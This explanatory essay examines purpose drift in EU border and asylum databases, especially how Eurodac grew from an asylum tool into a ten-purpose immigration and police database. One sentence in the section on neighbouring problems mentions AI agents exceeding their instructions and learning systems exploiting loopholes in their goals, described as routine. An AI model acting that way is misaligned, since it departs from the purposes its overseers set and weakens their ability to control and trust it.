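# Purpose drift in deployed AI systems: evidence from EU border and asylum databases

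## The databases and the rule that data serve a stated purpose

Purpose drift is the use of a system, or its data, for a task outside the purpose its makers stated when they set it up. Much of the literature calls this function creep. It can happen to any tool, and it matters for artificial intelligence because companies and public bodies now deploy AI systems that can do far more tasks than anyone has tested them on. Someone buys a system for one job, a colleague notices that it could do another, and they use it for the second job while relying on checks made only for the first.

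Purpose drift usually leaves few traces, but the European Union's border and asylum databases are an exception. Since the 1990s, European governments have built central databases about people who cross their borders, apply for visas or ask for asylum, and they need a new law to change what such a database is for. Each added use is therefore documented in a regulation, often in statistics, and occasionally in a court file. The best-documented case is Eurodac, a fingerprint database that the EU set up to administer asylum claims and later extended to other purposes, including police searches. The databases also closely resemble other deployed AI systems, since the software that matches a face with a stored record is a trained pattern recogniser.

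### Six systems

Most of the databases serve the Schengen area, the 29 European countries that have given up routine passport checks at their shared borders. The EU agency eu-LISA runs the central machines, and most of the dates and tasks below come from its *Year in Review 2025*. "Non-EU national" means a citizen of a country outside the EU, whom EU law calls a "third-country national".

| System | Whom it records | First purpose | Start | Running in late 2026? |
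|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schengen Information System (SIS) | Wanted or missing people, and non-EU nationals with no right to stay; also lost or stolen objects | Sharing alerts among police and border guards once checks at internal borders ended | 1995 | Yes |
| Visa Information System (VIS) | Applicants for short-stay visas | Processing visa applications | 2011 | Yes |
| Eurodac | Asylum applicants and people who cross the external border irregularly | Working out which country must examine an asylum claim | January 2003 | Yes, in a new version since June 2026 |
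| Entry/Exit System (EES) | Non-EU nationals on short stays | Recording entries and exits in place of passport stamps | October 2025, in stages | Yes, in full since 10 April 2026 |
| European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) | Travellers who need no visa and apply for permission to travel | Screening them before the journey | No date set | No |
| European Criminal Records Information System for third-country nationals (ECRIS-TCN) | Non-EU nationals and stateless people with a conviction in the EU | Showing which member states hold a person's criminal record | No launch announced | No |

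The systems hold different kinds of data. SIS contained 94.6 million alerts in 2025, but only about two million concerned people; the rest concerned items such as number plates and identity papers. The Brussels Times' *EU bolsters Schengen database with real-time alerts on terrorist suspects* (2026) reports that from 15 October 2026 member states may also enter information from trusted non-EU countries about suspected terrorists and serious criminals. VIS held 49.7 million visa applications in 2025, and eu-LISA is rebuilding it to include long-stay visas and residence permits, with a start planned for 2027 or 2028. Eurodac held 7.2 million sets of fingerprints. The EES, which records facial images, fingerprints and passport details, is the newest system in operation and has grown fastest. The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout*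 (2026) reports that it had registered more than 160 million entries and exits by August 2026.

The launch of ETIAS has been delayed repeatedly. Its operators planned to open it in the last quarter of 2026 until that summer, when they postponed it indefinitely, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). The European Commission confirmed in Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* that it had not yet chosen a new date, and Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) still gave none in mid-October. When the system opens, travellers from almost 60 countries will fill in a form and pay €20, and software will compare their answers with SIS, VIS, the EES and the files of Europol and Interpol, as set out in eu-LISA's *Pre-travel Screening of Visa-exempt Visitors for Security and Migration Risks*.

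The evidence on ECRIS-TCN is thinner. The EU adopted the system's founding law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/816*, in April 2019, and the European Commission expected the system to be working in the first quarter of 2026. eu-LISA began compliance testing with member states in 2025. Nobody seems to have announced a launch since. The updates on eu-LISA's *News and Events* page from July to 27 November 2026 include monthly statistics for the new Eurodac but no announcement that ECRIS-TCN has started.

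### Templates, checks and searches

All four working systems use biometric data, which are measurements of the body that identify a person. For a fingerprint, a scanner takes an image, and software finds the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, which examiners call minutiae. The software records each point's position and the direction of the ridge there in a list called a template. To compare two prints, it uses their templates instead of the images. It shifts and turns one template over the other, counts the points that coincide, and gives the pair a score.

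For faces, developers instead train a neural network on a very large number of photographs until it converts pictures of the same person into nearly the same row of numbers and pictures of different people into rows that are far apart. Each row, typically several hundred numbers long, is a face template, and the distance between two templates gives the score. Since May 2025, a shared matching service has stored these templates centrally, at first for VIS and then for the EES as well.

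Two scans of the same finger are never exactly alike, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats two templates as coming from the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between strangers but makes the system miss more true matches.

The same software can serve two rather different tasks. In a one-to-one check, it compares a person with one claimed identity: a border guard wants to know whether the man holding a visa is the man who applied for it. In a one-to-many search, it compares a person with every record in the database: an asylum officer wants to know whether any country has registered this applicant before. The second task is much harder to get right, and a little arithmetic explains why. Let *f* be the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison. In a one-to-one check with an impostor, the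 risk of a false match is simply *f*. In a search through *N* records, none of which belongs to the person, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

provided the errors are independent, and this is close to *N* × *f* as long as that product is small. Take an *f* of one in a million, purely for illustration. That is excellent for a check at a border post. In a search through Eurodac's 7.2 million sets it would produce about seven wrong matches every time. To bring false matches down to roughly one search in 140, *f* would have to be one in a billion. This is one reason why Eurodac takes all ten fingers, which together distinguish people far better than one.

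Designers can also limit what a search returns. A hit/no-hit search shows only whether a matching record exists, and the searcher has to request the rest. ECRIS-TCN will work this way, according to eu-LISA's *Combatting Cross-Border Crime*. A court or prosecutor will learn which member states hold a criminal record on the person, then request the convictions from those states through the older network for exchanging criminal records. The original Eurodac also held little information. It stored no names, only fingerprints, the person's sex, a reference number, and the place and date of the application or border crossing.

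Even a bare hit reveals something about a person, and what it reveals depends on who is in the database. A hit in ECRIS-TCN means that a court in the EU has convicted the person. A hit in Eurodac can mean that the person once asked for asylum, which some people have strong reasons to keep private.

### Why the purpose matters

Nothing in a fingerprint template ties it to the task for which an official collected it. An asylum office, a murder squad or a benefits agency can use the same list of ridge endings equally well. Any limit on its use must therefore come from elsewhere, and in European law it comes mainly from purpose limitation, the rule that whoever collects personal data for a stated purpose may not use them in ways incompatible with that purpose.

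Suppose a woman lands in Italy and asks for asylum. An officer takes her fingerprints and sends them to Eurodac. She has no real choice, because EU law obliges Italy to take them and she needs Italy's protection. The officer gives her a narrow reason, that the prints help settle which country must deal with her claim. Six years later, a detective in another country lifts a print from the window frame of a burgled house and wants to run it through Eurodac.

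Simply letting the detective search the asylum database would be wrong for several reasons. The woman was compelled to give her prints on terms she was told, and the authorities would be changing those terms when she can no longer withdraw and cannot change her fingerprints. The search would also expose her to a risk that her neighbours do not face. If the police hold no general register of citizens' fingerprints, a search of the asylum database can throw suspicion only on people who once sought asylum, and any false match will fall on one of them. The asylum system may also suffer, because people who expect the police to search their prints have a reason to avoid giving them.

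The detective can reply that if the woman is innocent, the search will almost certainly not match her and she will never hear of it. If she did break in, it is odd for an asylum claim to shield her. The data already exist, and the householder also has an interest in having the crime solved. I think most people would find this persuasive for a single serious crime, which is why lawmakers have often accepted it.

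But the same argument applies equally well to the next use, and the one after that. Once a database exists, the added downside of each further search is always small, and the benefit can always be made to look large. Purpose limitation requires whoever wants a new use to state it and justify it separately, instead of relying on the fact that the data already exist.

### The rule in the legal texts

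The oldest binding version of the rule is in Convention 108, a 1981 treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Article 5 allows the storage of personal data only for "specified and legitimate purposes" and bars any use incompatible with them. It also requires that the data not be excessive for the purpose, and that they be kept in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. An authority that widens the purpose therefore loosens these limits too. Article 9 lets states depart from the rule by law where this is necessary in a democratic society, for instance to suppress crime.

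Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, makes the protection of personal data a right. Data processing must be fair, "for specified purposes", and based on consent or another legitimate basis in law. Article 8 does not use the word "incompatible", but the Charter ranks above ordinary EU legislation, so EU lawmakers must respect it. Under Article 52, they may limit the right only by law, in proportion to a genuine aim, and without destroying its essence.

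The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, contains the version of the rule that most officials encounter. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and may not process them further in a manner incompatible with those purposes. Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place. Any other new use must pass a compatibility test with several factors, unless the person consents or a suitable law permits the use. Asylum offices normally work under the GDPR.

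The police work under Directive 2016/680, which the EU adopted together with the GDPR. Article 4(1)(b) states the purpose rule in almost the same words as the GDPR, but Article 4(2) weakens it considerably. Police may use data for a different law enforcement purpose from the original one as long as the law authorises them to do so and the use is necessary and proportionate. On those conditions, they can use fingerprints from a burglary inquiry in a fraud inquiry without checking whether the two purposes are compatible. Moving data out of law enforcement still requires specific authorisation in law. In the example above, the woman's prints would therefore pass from a stricter regime to a looser one on reaching the detective, and her main remaining protection would be whatever conditions Eurodac's own regulation attached to the search.

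These texts bind the officials who use the databases quite tightly but the legislature more loosely, because a new law can add a purpose if it meets the Charter's conditions. Lawmakers can also state several purposes at the outset, as they did for ETIAS. It has yet to process its first application, but according to eu-LISA its tasks already include passing information to police forces and Europol in specific cases of terrorism or serious crime. Police who use it this way will be acting within its stated purpose.

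### Who runs the systems and who supervises them

The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments are represented, decide what each database is for, normally on a proposal from the Commission. eu-LISA then builds and operates the central systems, but it does not decide whose data go in. It took over VIS in December 2012 and SIS and Eurodac in the first half of 2013.

The member states' consulates, border guards, asylum offices and police enter the records, carry out most of the searches and are responsible for the accuracy of what they enter. Each state designates the authorities that may search the databases, and eu-LISA publishes the lists for SIS and Eurodac. Europol, the EU's police agency, can also search some of the systems.

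Supervision is divided the same way. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority, oversees how eu-LISA, Europol and other EU bodies handle personal data. A national data protection authority in each country does the same for that country's offices and police. If a German officer searches Eurodac and finds a record that Italy entered, the German authority can examine the search, the Italian authority can examine the entry, and the EDPS can examine the central system. The supervisors meet to coordinate their work, but each has powers only over its own part.

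## What counts as purpose drift

Purpose drift requires a stated purpose and a use that falls outside it. Whether a use qualifies can depend on who states the purpose, when they state it, and how precisely. EU lawmakers have rewritten Eurodac's purpose more than once, so a police search that would have broken the rules in 2005 can comply with them today. Some people would call that drift and others would call it legislation, depending on what they think the term should cover.

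### Koops's definition

The most careful attempt to settle what counts as purpose drift is *The concept of function creep*, by the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021). Koops pointed out that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase "function creep" and that none had analysed it. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system.

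A system's proper activity is what it ought to do, as opposed to what it can do. The glossary entry *function creep*, from a Utrecht course on digital ethics, gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. Similarly, Eurodac could have identified burglars from its first day, but its proper activity was helping to sort out asylum claims.

"Transformative" means a change of kind. If Eurodac stores twice as many fingerprints to answer the same asylum question, its activity has grown but not changed in kind. Searching it for a murder investigation is a different activity. "Imperceptibly" means that people do not notice the change of kind while it happens, usually because each step looks like a little more of the same. The change is contestable because it is transformative. If the system now does something different in kind, people can reasonably disagree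 about whether it should, and they deserve a justification. Koops also distinguishes function creep from innovation, which may transform a system just as much, because function creep involves a failure to acknowledge that there is a change to discuss.

*Reassembling surveillance creep*, by Bøge and Lauritsen, reconstructs a Danish case of purpose drift. Denmark's police opened a DNA database in 2000 for crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary had not come up in six years of political debate, and the law barred the police from registering a person charged with it. But a loophole let them store unidentified profiles from any crime scene. The old laboratory technique had needed visible blood or semen, but a new one could extract a profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt. Police on the island of Bornholm, which had a burglary problem, collected butts and bottles from burgled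 houses and had the profiles stored. They then compared these with a blood sample from each person charged with burglary, without registering the sample. One match led to 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method, and by 2004 the unidentified profiles from burglaries greatly outnumbered all the other profiles in the database combined. Parliament widened the law in 2005.

The case fits Koops's definition well except for the word "imperceptibly". The Bornholm practice became public in early 2001, so anyone who followed the news could have noticed the change. Yet for four years parliament did not decide whether the database should be used this way. The definition of "purpose drift" used here therefore omits "imperceptibly". Reading documents is enough to check a use against a stated purpose, but it is much harder to establish who noticed a change, and when.

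### The objection that repurposing is normal

A guest essay published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the social consequences of AI, rejects this framing. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues that developers build face recognition and similar systems to be repurposed, and that this flexibility is one of their core features. A model that finds tents in satellite images can estimate how many people live in a camp, and it could serve an army equally well. Kornweitz thinks that treating each new use as an aberration wrongly implies that somebody normally has the system's functions under control, and calls creep the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, had already quoted the media scholar Mark Andrejevic's observation that the same database tools serve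 marketing and the tracking of terrorists, which makes creep "all but irresistible".

Kornweitz's main case concerns the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, which keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE. When the WFP announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. The WFP said Palantir had no access to the personal data. The workers still had good reason to be afraid, even though nobody had changed what the system did.

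Koops's account can answer much of Kornweitz's criticism. Koops never claims that creep is rare, and he opens by calling it a well-known phenomenon. Something that happens all the time can still need justifying each time. Kornweitz also reads the definition as a claim about technical properties, but "proper activity" concerns what a system ought to do. An accountant who can access every account in the firm is still allowed to pay only approved bills. Koops proposes regularly assessing what a system is doing, arguing openly that any change fits its job, and taking measures where it does not. If repurposing is the normal condition of these systems, this routine is needed even more.

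The Syrian case is harder for him because, by his definition, no drift had occurred. It seems better to say that the workers reasonably feared drift than to apply the word to every use people can imagine, since every database would then have drifted on the day it opened.

Kornweitz does raise a real problem for Koops, because whoever states a system's purpose also determines what counts as departing from it, and the people whose data the system holds rarely get to state that purpose.

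### Neighbouring problems

Feature creep means that a product keeps acquiring functions. The new Eurodac stores facial images, names and nationalities alongside fingerprints, according to the European Parliament's *Eurodac Regulation*, a summary of the 2024 law. If an asylum officer uses the photograph to confirm a match that worn fingertips left uncertain, the new feature serves the system's original purpose. New features make drift easier, however, because a detective with a still from a street camera can use a database of faces but not one of fingerprints.

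Misuse by one official does not change the accepted use of a database. An officer who looks up a former partner breaks a rule that colleagues still follow, and the remedy is to discipline the officer. The misuse becomes drift when colleagues start doing the same and their superiors count on it in their planning. The Bornholm method spread in roughly this way, although the officers there stayed within the letter of the law.

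Model drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when the task stays the same but the incoming data change, perhaps because a hospital buys new scanners or its patients grow older. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes such a shift between development and practice as well documented in clinical AI. Purpose drift can also reduce accuracy, because a new task usually brings new data. Retraining may correct model drift, but it cannot settle whether the police should search asylum records.

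In purpose drift, users change what they ask the software to do, and the software does it. This differs from an AI agent exceeding its instructions, where people's purpose stays the same but the software departs from it. For example, a learning system may exploit a loophole in its goal, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls routine.

Safeguard rollback, a concept related to drift, also matters for the databases. Naarttijärvi (2022), in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, describes surveillance powers whose aim remains largely the same while the protections around them weaken. Lawmakers first accept strict limits to make a power look proportionate, and later somebody argues that those limits make it work badly. If the EU kept the purpose of police searches in Eurodac but dropped some of the conditions, that would be a rollback. It would harm the same people as drift,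 but comparing the new use with the old purpose would not reveal it.

### Authorised and validated

Someone who finds that a system has drifted still has to ask whether a law, a contract or a responsible body has permitted the new use, and whether anyone has measured how accurate the system is in that use, on the people, data and decisions concerned. The two answers are independent, so there are four possible cases.

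| | Validated | Not validated |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | An asylum office searches Eurodac with all ten fingerprints to find an earlier claim | Police search other countries' DNA databases under the EU law of 2008, before geneticists have agreed on enough common markers |
| Not authorised | Danish police register a charged burglar's DNA profile before 2005 | A doctor pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot that the hospital has neither approved nor tested |

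The asylum search is the task Eurodac exists for. The cross-border DNA searches had full legal authority, but the national databases recorded partly different stretches of DNA. Bøge and Lauritsen report that the small overlap, together with a huge increase in the number of comparisons, could produce false matches, and geneticists had to extend the common set of markers. As in other one-to-many searches, the risk of a false match grew with the number of comparisons.

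In the Danish example, the obstacle was legal, not scientific, because a DNA profile identifies a burglar just as well as a murderer. The doctor, by contrast, has neither permission nor evidence. *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* (2026) studied clinicians' use of AI tools that their institutions do not provide. It did not assess whether clinicians use these tools appropriately, but it urges them to check independently any output with even a remote bearing on a patient's care.

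Evidence that validates an AI system for one use may not validate it for another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) calls for assessors to specify the inference a system supports, the population, the setting, the time horizon and the part the output plays in the decision. For example, evidence that a chatbot drafts good messages for a clinician to review does not show that it can safely advise patients on its own. The model and the patients may be the same in both uses, but in the second no clinician is there to catch the errors.

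None of the four cases is the same as drift. When Danish police registered burglars after 2005, the use was authorised and the laboratory work was validated, but the use was far from the purpose for which parliament had set up the database.

### Five hard cases

Consider first a case where lawmakers add a purpose before a person's data are entered. A woman applies for asylum in Italy in September 2026. The new Eurodac law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024), applies from 12 June 2026 (EU Law Analysis, 2024), and its title already lists asylum and temporary protection, the identification of people staying illegally, and searches by police and Europol. If a detective later finds her in the database, the law already allowed that use when her data were entered. Yet Eurodac as a system has drifted a long way from its purpose in 2003. The definition therefore needs two reference points, the purpose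 stated when the system began and the purpose stated when a given person's data were entered. A legislature could exploit this by listing every imaginable purpose at the outset. The requirement that purposes be specific exists partly to prevent that, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives "product development" as an example of a purpose too vague to be lawful.

A law that reaches old records is the clearest case of drift. Suppose Germany sent a man's fingerprints to Eurodac in 2009, when no police force could search it for crimes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) opened the database to the police, and its thirteenth recital, a numbered statement of reasons, says that this "constitutes a change of the original purpose of Eurodac". The same recital requires the law to be precise enough "to allow individuals to adjust their conduct",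 but the man cannot change what he did in 2009. If Germany had recognised him as a refugee, the law also changed how Eurodac handled his record. Eurodac used to block the records of recognised refugees, so it logged a hit but informed no member state. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2016) explained that the new law replaced blocking with marking, so states now learn of such hits.

The third case is a change in who the system covers. Eurodac used to store fingerprints from the age of 14 and now stores them from the age of six. If officials use a six-year-old's prints only to work out which country must examine her claim, the purpose has not changed. The earlier accuracy tests may not hold for small fingers, but that is a problem of validation. However, Biometric Update's *EU adds face photos to Eurodac fingerprint database* quotes a statement that defends the lower age as a way to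 trace missing children, establish family links and keep children away from traffickers. Those are good reasons, but they have nothing to do with allocating asylum claims. Adding them is purpose drift, and would be even if the age had stayed at 14.

Sometimes the data stay the same but someone searches them with a new tool. A faster matching program that answers the same question changes nothing important. The problem starts when a tool makes a new question practical, as saliva analysis did in Denmark. A workable test is whether the stated purpose ever needed this kind of search. European Union lawmakers applied something like it in 2013, when they acknowledged that Eurodac's original purpose did not require searches with prints from crime scenes. The test works only if the purpose is stated precisely enough, since "to identify persons" would cover nearly any search of a fingerprint database.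 *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023), which asks what should count as repurposing short of a completely new task, argues that the way organisations typically word their purposes also hinders them from reusing data in a meaningful way.

The last case is a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, which has no stated task to depart from. The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider intends, as specified in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (quoted in full in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). Providers of general-purpose models mostly set limits by saying what users may not do. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) notes that most major AI companies attach acceptable use policies to their models. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source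 AI Models* (2024) examined the documentation that developers publish with freely available models and counted 87 passages on out-of-scope uses. Just over half warned against critical tasks, including producing factually correct text. A list of forbidden uses can be used to identify a breach of the terms, but not a shift from one permitted use to another.

Purpose drift is a departure from the purpose a system was deployed for. Suppose a city council sets up a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection, and staff in the housing office begin using it to rank applicants for flats. This is purpose drift because the council gave the system a purpose, even though the underlying model never had one.

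Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, would go further and attach a purpose to the model itself. Developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which they collected the training data. In their example, a hospital trains a model to detect depression from patients' voices and then passes it to an insurer, which runs it on callers to its hotline. No patient's record leaves the hospital, and if the training has made the model anonymous, data protection law does not restrict the transfer. The worry is realistic, since heise online's *AI models* reports that one company already offers employers software to spot depressed applicants by voice. The rule would make drift easy to recognise in a single-task model, but it is hard to see how it would work for a language model trained on much of the public internet, which people wrote for many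 different purposes.

### Can a use that parliament enacted be drift?

The two Eurodac laws raise an argument that would exclude most of the databases' history from the subject altogether.

1. The purpose of a public database is whatever the legislature has written into the law that governs it.
2. A legislature that may write the purpose may also rewrite it.
3. When it does so, it acts in public and gives reasons, so the change is acknowledged.
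4. A use is drift only if it lies outside the purpose now in force, or if nobody acknowledged the change.
5. So a use that parliament has enacted is never drift.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who dislikes it has to reject one of them.

The law may not be the only source of a database's purpose. The 2013 regulation supports the view that it is, since Article 1, which EU Monitor reprints, allows the processing of data in Eurodac only for purposes that the law sets out. But people also form expectations from the setting in which they hand over information. *Technology as uncharted territory* (Mussgnug, 2024) applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to AI. On this theory, each social setting has its own norms about what information may flow to whom. A patient expects a doctor to consult a colleague, but not the patient's employer. An asylum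 office, where people ask a state for protection, plausibly has such norms too. The GDPR gives these expectations some legal weight when an organisation assesses whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. Someone who thinks only the law counts can answer that unwritten norms are vague and disputed, while anyone can read a regulation. That is a good reason to give the law priority, but it does not show that the law is the only source.

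The legislature can rewrite a purpose within the limits of the Charter, but it cannot change what it stated earlier, or what an officer told the man whose fingerprints Germany took in 2009. Anyone who argues that rewriting the purpose removes the drift also has to account for recital 13, in which the lawmakers themselves describe a change of the original purpose.

Whether legislating for a new use counts as acknowledging it depends on whether the law or the practice came first. In Denmark, police districts had made a practice normal by 2004 and parliament legislated for it in 2005, when refusing would have meant dismantling something that solved burglaries. Scholars have also found creep where parliament debated openly. Dahl and Sætnan (2009), in *It all happened so slowly*, drew partly on parliamentary debates to study Norway's DNA database, which the state had expanded considerably in 2008,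 and treated its growth as arguably function creep. Open debate offers less protection in the case of Eurodac, because it works best when those affected can vote out the lawmakers, and hardly anyone in Eurodac can.

The fourth premise matters most, because it replaces the purpose stated at the start with the purpose now in force. On that reading, drift just means illegality, and successive laws could turn Eurodac into a general police register of foreigners without any drift. The original purpose is the better yardstick, but it classes some changes as drift even though they were lawful, openly debated and perhaps right, so the word can no longer serve as an accusation. Bøge and Lauritsen accept this for their own term, saying that surveillance creep is not necessarily a bad thing. Critics of an enacted use then have to say what is wrong with it, for example that it breaks a promise to people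 already in the database or that nobody has tested the software for it. Parliament can supply missing legal authority by passing a law, but that doesn't change how often the software confuses two people.

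## New purposes added by law: Eurodac from 2000 to 2026

The Council adopted the first Eurodac law in December 2000, and the Parliament and the Council replaced it in 2013 and again in 2024. Article 1 of each law lists the database's purposes, which have grown in number from one to ten. The later laws also changed the rules on whose fingerprints the system keeps, how long it keeps them and what it compares them with.

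### One purpose, and rules to match

The first Eurodac law supported the Dublin Convention, a 1990 treaty among European governments that set out which country must examine an asylum claim. To apply it, officials had to find out whether an applicant had already claimed asylum elsewhere or had entered through another country. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) therefore tasked Eurodac with helping to determine the responsible state, "and otherwise to facilitate" the Convention's application.

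Even this system was wider than governments had first planned. According to an explanatory text reprinted by EU Monitor, ministers agreed and then froze a draft protocol in March 1999 that added people caught crossing the border irregularly and allowed checks on people found illegally present. The 2000 regulation kept both groups but tied their inclusion closely to asylum.

States had to take all the fingerprints of every asylum applicant aged 14 or over. Eurodac kept these for ten years and compared them with prints from other states. It kept the prints of irregular border crossers for two years, "for the sole purpose of comparison" with those of people who applied for asylum later, and never compared border crossers' prints with each other. When officials found someone staying illegally, they could check that person's prints against those of asylum applicants only, to see whether the person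 had claimed asylum elsewhere. The central unit had to erase the prints it had been sent once it returned the result.

Suppose Greek police caught a man on a beach in 2005, Belgian police found him on a train a year later, and he never asked for asylum. Eurodac held his prints from Greece and its software could have matched them, but the Belgian search would have come back negative because the rules excluded border crossers' prints. An immigration officer would have liked to know that he had passed through Greece, but this had no bearing on an asylum claim, since he had made none.

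Lawmakers were also cautious about recognised refugees, whose records Eurodac blocked. Article 12 required a decision five years after the system started, based on statistics, on whether to unblock those records or erase them. The decision was due in early 2008, but lawmakers did not make it until 2013, when they chose to unblock the records.

### How the police got in

The Commission raised the idea of police access to Eurodac in a communication of 24 November 2005, less than three years after the database began operating. As lawmakers later summarised it in the recitals of the European Union's 2013 regulation, the idea would let internal security authorities search Eurodac if they had a substantiated suspicion that the perpetrator of a terrorist or other serious crime had applied for asylum. The crime had to be "so reprehensible" that it justified searching a database of people with clean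 records, and the threshold for searching it had to be significantly higher than for a criminal database.

In September 2009 the Commission formally proposed giving police access to Eurodac. The proposal lapsed that December because the Lisbon Treaty took effect and abolished the kind of police decision on which it relied. The Commission left police access out of its revised Eurodac plans in 2010 but put it back on 30 May 2012, explaining that the negotiations on a package of new asylum laws required police access as part of a balanced deal.

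The Council of the European Union's *Amended proposal for a Regulation* (2012), a negotiating text, still bears a file number from 2008, when the Commission opened the file to update the asylum rules. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, describes the resulting regulation as the last text of the asylum package. Police access therefore returned as part of a political bargain. The police may still have needed it, but the bargain helps explain why the Commission offered so little new evidence in 2012 and relied on the impact assessment it had written for the 2009 proposal.

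The Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation in June 2013, and police forces and Europol could search Eurodac from 20 July 2015. Lawmakers left the asylum purpose in its own paragraph of Article 1 and covered police searches in a second paragraph, which "also lays down the conditions" for them. Read strictly, the 2013 law has one purpose and one set of conditions, although almost everyone counts two purposes. The change is plainer in the rule on irregular border crossers, where lawmakers kept the old sentence about comparing their fingerprints with those of later asylum applicants and added "and for the purposes laid down in Article 1(2)", meaning police searches.

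### Did the police need it?

The argument for access went roughly as follows. Terrorism and other serious crimes do enough harm to justify some intrusion on privacy. Investigators sometimes hold a fingerprint they cannot identify because the person who left it is in no police database but once applied for asylum. No less intrusive method would identify that person, so the police should be able to search Eurodac on strict conditions.

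The 2013 regulation defined serious crimes as offences on the European arrest warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison under national law. The list includes murder, rape and human trafficking, but also fraud, forgery of official documents and trafficking in stolen vehicles. It leaves out ordinary burglary, so the detective with the print from the window frame could not have used Eurodac. In 2005 the Commission had said the crime should be reprehensible enough to justify searching innocent people's records, a standard that fits murder much better than trafficking in stolen cars.

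The claim about unidentified fingerprints met more resistance. In its opinion of September 2012, the EDPS accepted that a fingerprint database could be a useful extra tool against crime, but objected that this did not make it necessary. It also said that the Commission's evidence was insufficient and out of date, and that the police should not get the data merely because they already existed. It asked for a new impact assessment. The Commission's earlier assessment had described a structural gap, in that investigators had no single system for finding out which country, if any, held information on an asylum seeker.

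The same gap exists for citizens. Where the police hold no general register of citizens' fingerprints, they cannot identify the print of a citizen who has never been arrested. The gap for asylum seekers stands out because a database exists that could fill it. The Meijers Committee, a Dutch group of experts on immigration, refugee and criminal law, objected to treating the two groups differently. The difference is easier to defend for someone who arrived without papers last month, because that person is also missing from population registers and other ordinary sources, so the police know less about them. This defence is much weaker for a refugee who has lived at a registered address for eight years.

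The EDPS also thought the police already had less intrusive means. Police forces can search one another's fingerprint databases under the 2008 EU law known as Prüm, and they can ask colleagues abroad for information. The Commission argued that a request abroad helps only if the investigator knows which country to ask, and that Prüm finds asylum seekers only where a country keeps their prints with its police records.

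Lawmakers partly accommodated this objection by allowing the police to search Eurodac only after their national databases, Prüm and the visa database had failed to identify the person. An official therefore had to check the disputed general claim in each case. The European Union's 2024 regulation removes much of this restriction. The police must still check national databases and Prüm in many cases, but a hit there no longer rules out a search in Eurodac because, according to the recitals, suspects may use several identities.

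UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, warned that police access to Eurodac would stigmatise asylum seekers by associating them with crime, and that their data might reach the governments they had fled. Supporters could answer the second concern by citing the ban on passing Eurodac records to most non-EU countries, but their answer on stigma was weaker. The Commission's own evaluation against the Charter had raised the risk of indirect discrimination. Lawmakers responded by asking for regular checks on whether it had occurred, and kept that instruction in 2024.

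On the evidence available in 2012, the EDPS had the stronger argument about necessity. The Commission's case was plausible, and probably true for some investigations. But it depended on how many serious offenders the police could identify only through Eurodac, and nobody could know that until they started searching it.

### From asylum tool to immigration database

Work on the next expansion began before the last one had taken effect. In May 2015, two months before the police could search Eurodac, the Commission announced that it would explore adding facial recognition to the database. That October the Council endorsed a plan to explore using the data for returns, the EU's term for removing people who have no right to stay.

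The Commission published its proposal in May 2016. The migration law scholar Vavoula (2020) reports in *Transforming Eurodac from 2016 to the New Pact* that the Commission called the new aim "wider immigration purposes". EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2016)272* (2016) shows that some of the edits were small. For example, the Commission replaced "fingerprints" with "biometrics" in an old recital that had called fingerprints an important element in establishing identity.

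Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in mid-2018, but it stalled because the EU was handling its asylum laws as a package and governments could not agree on a successor to the Dublin rules. The text of the deal stayed secret for years, as Vavoula notes in *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database* (2024). In September 2020 the Commission proposed further amendments, including linking all the records of one person so that Eurodac could count applicants as well as applications, creating a separate category for people rescued at sea, and flagging people who might be dangerous. The negotiators settled the text in December 2023, and it became law in May 2024.

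Vavoula counts ten purposes in Article 1 of the new law, one for each of its lettered points:

- administering asylum claims;
- supporting resettlement;
- controlling irregular immigration, including by identifying people who are staying illegally;
- protecting children;
- police searches;
- identifying people through a store of identity data that several databases share;
- supporting ETIAS;
- supporting VIS;
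- producing statistics;
- administering temporary protection, the emergency status that the EU gave to people fleeing Ukraine.

The ten changes differ in how seriously they can affect people. Better statistics pose little threat to anyone, but identifying someone for removal can determine where they spend the rest of their life.

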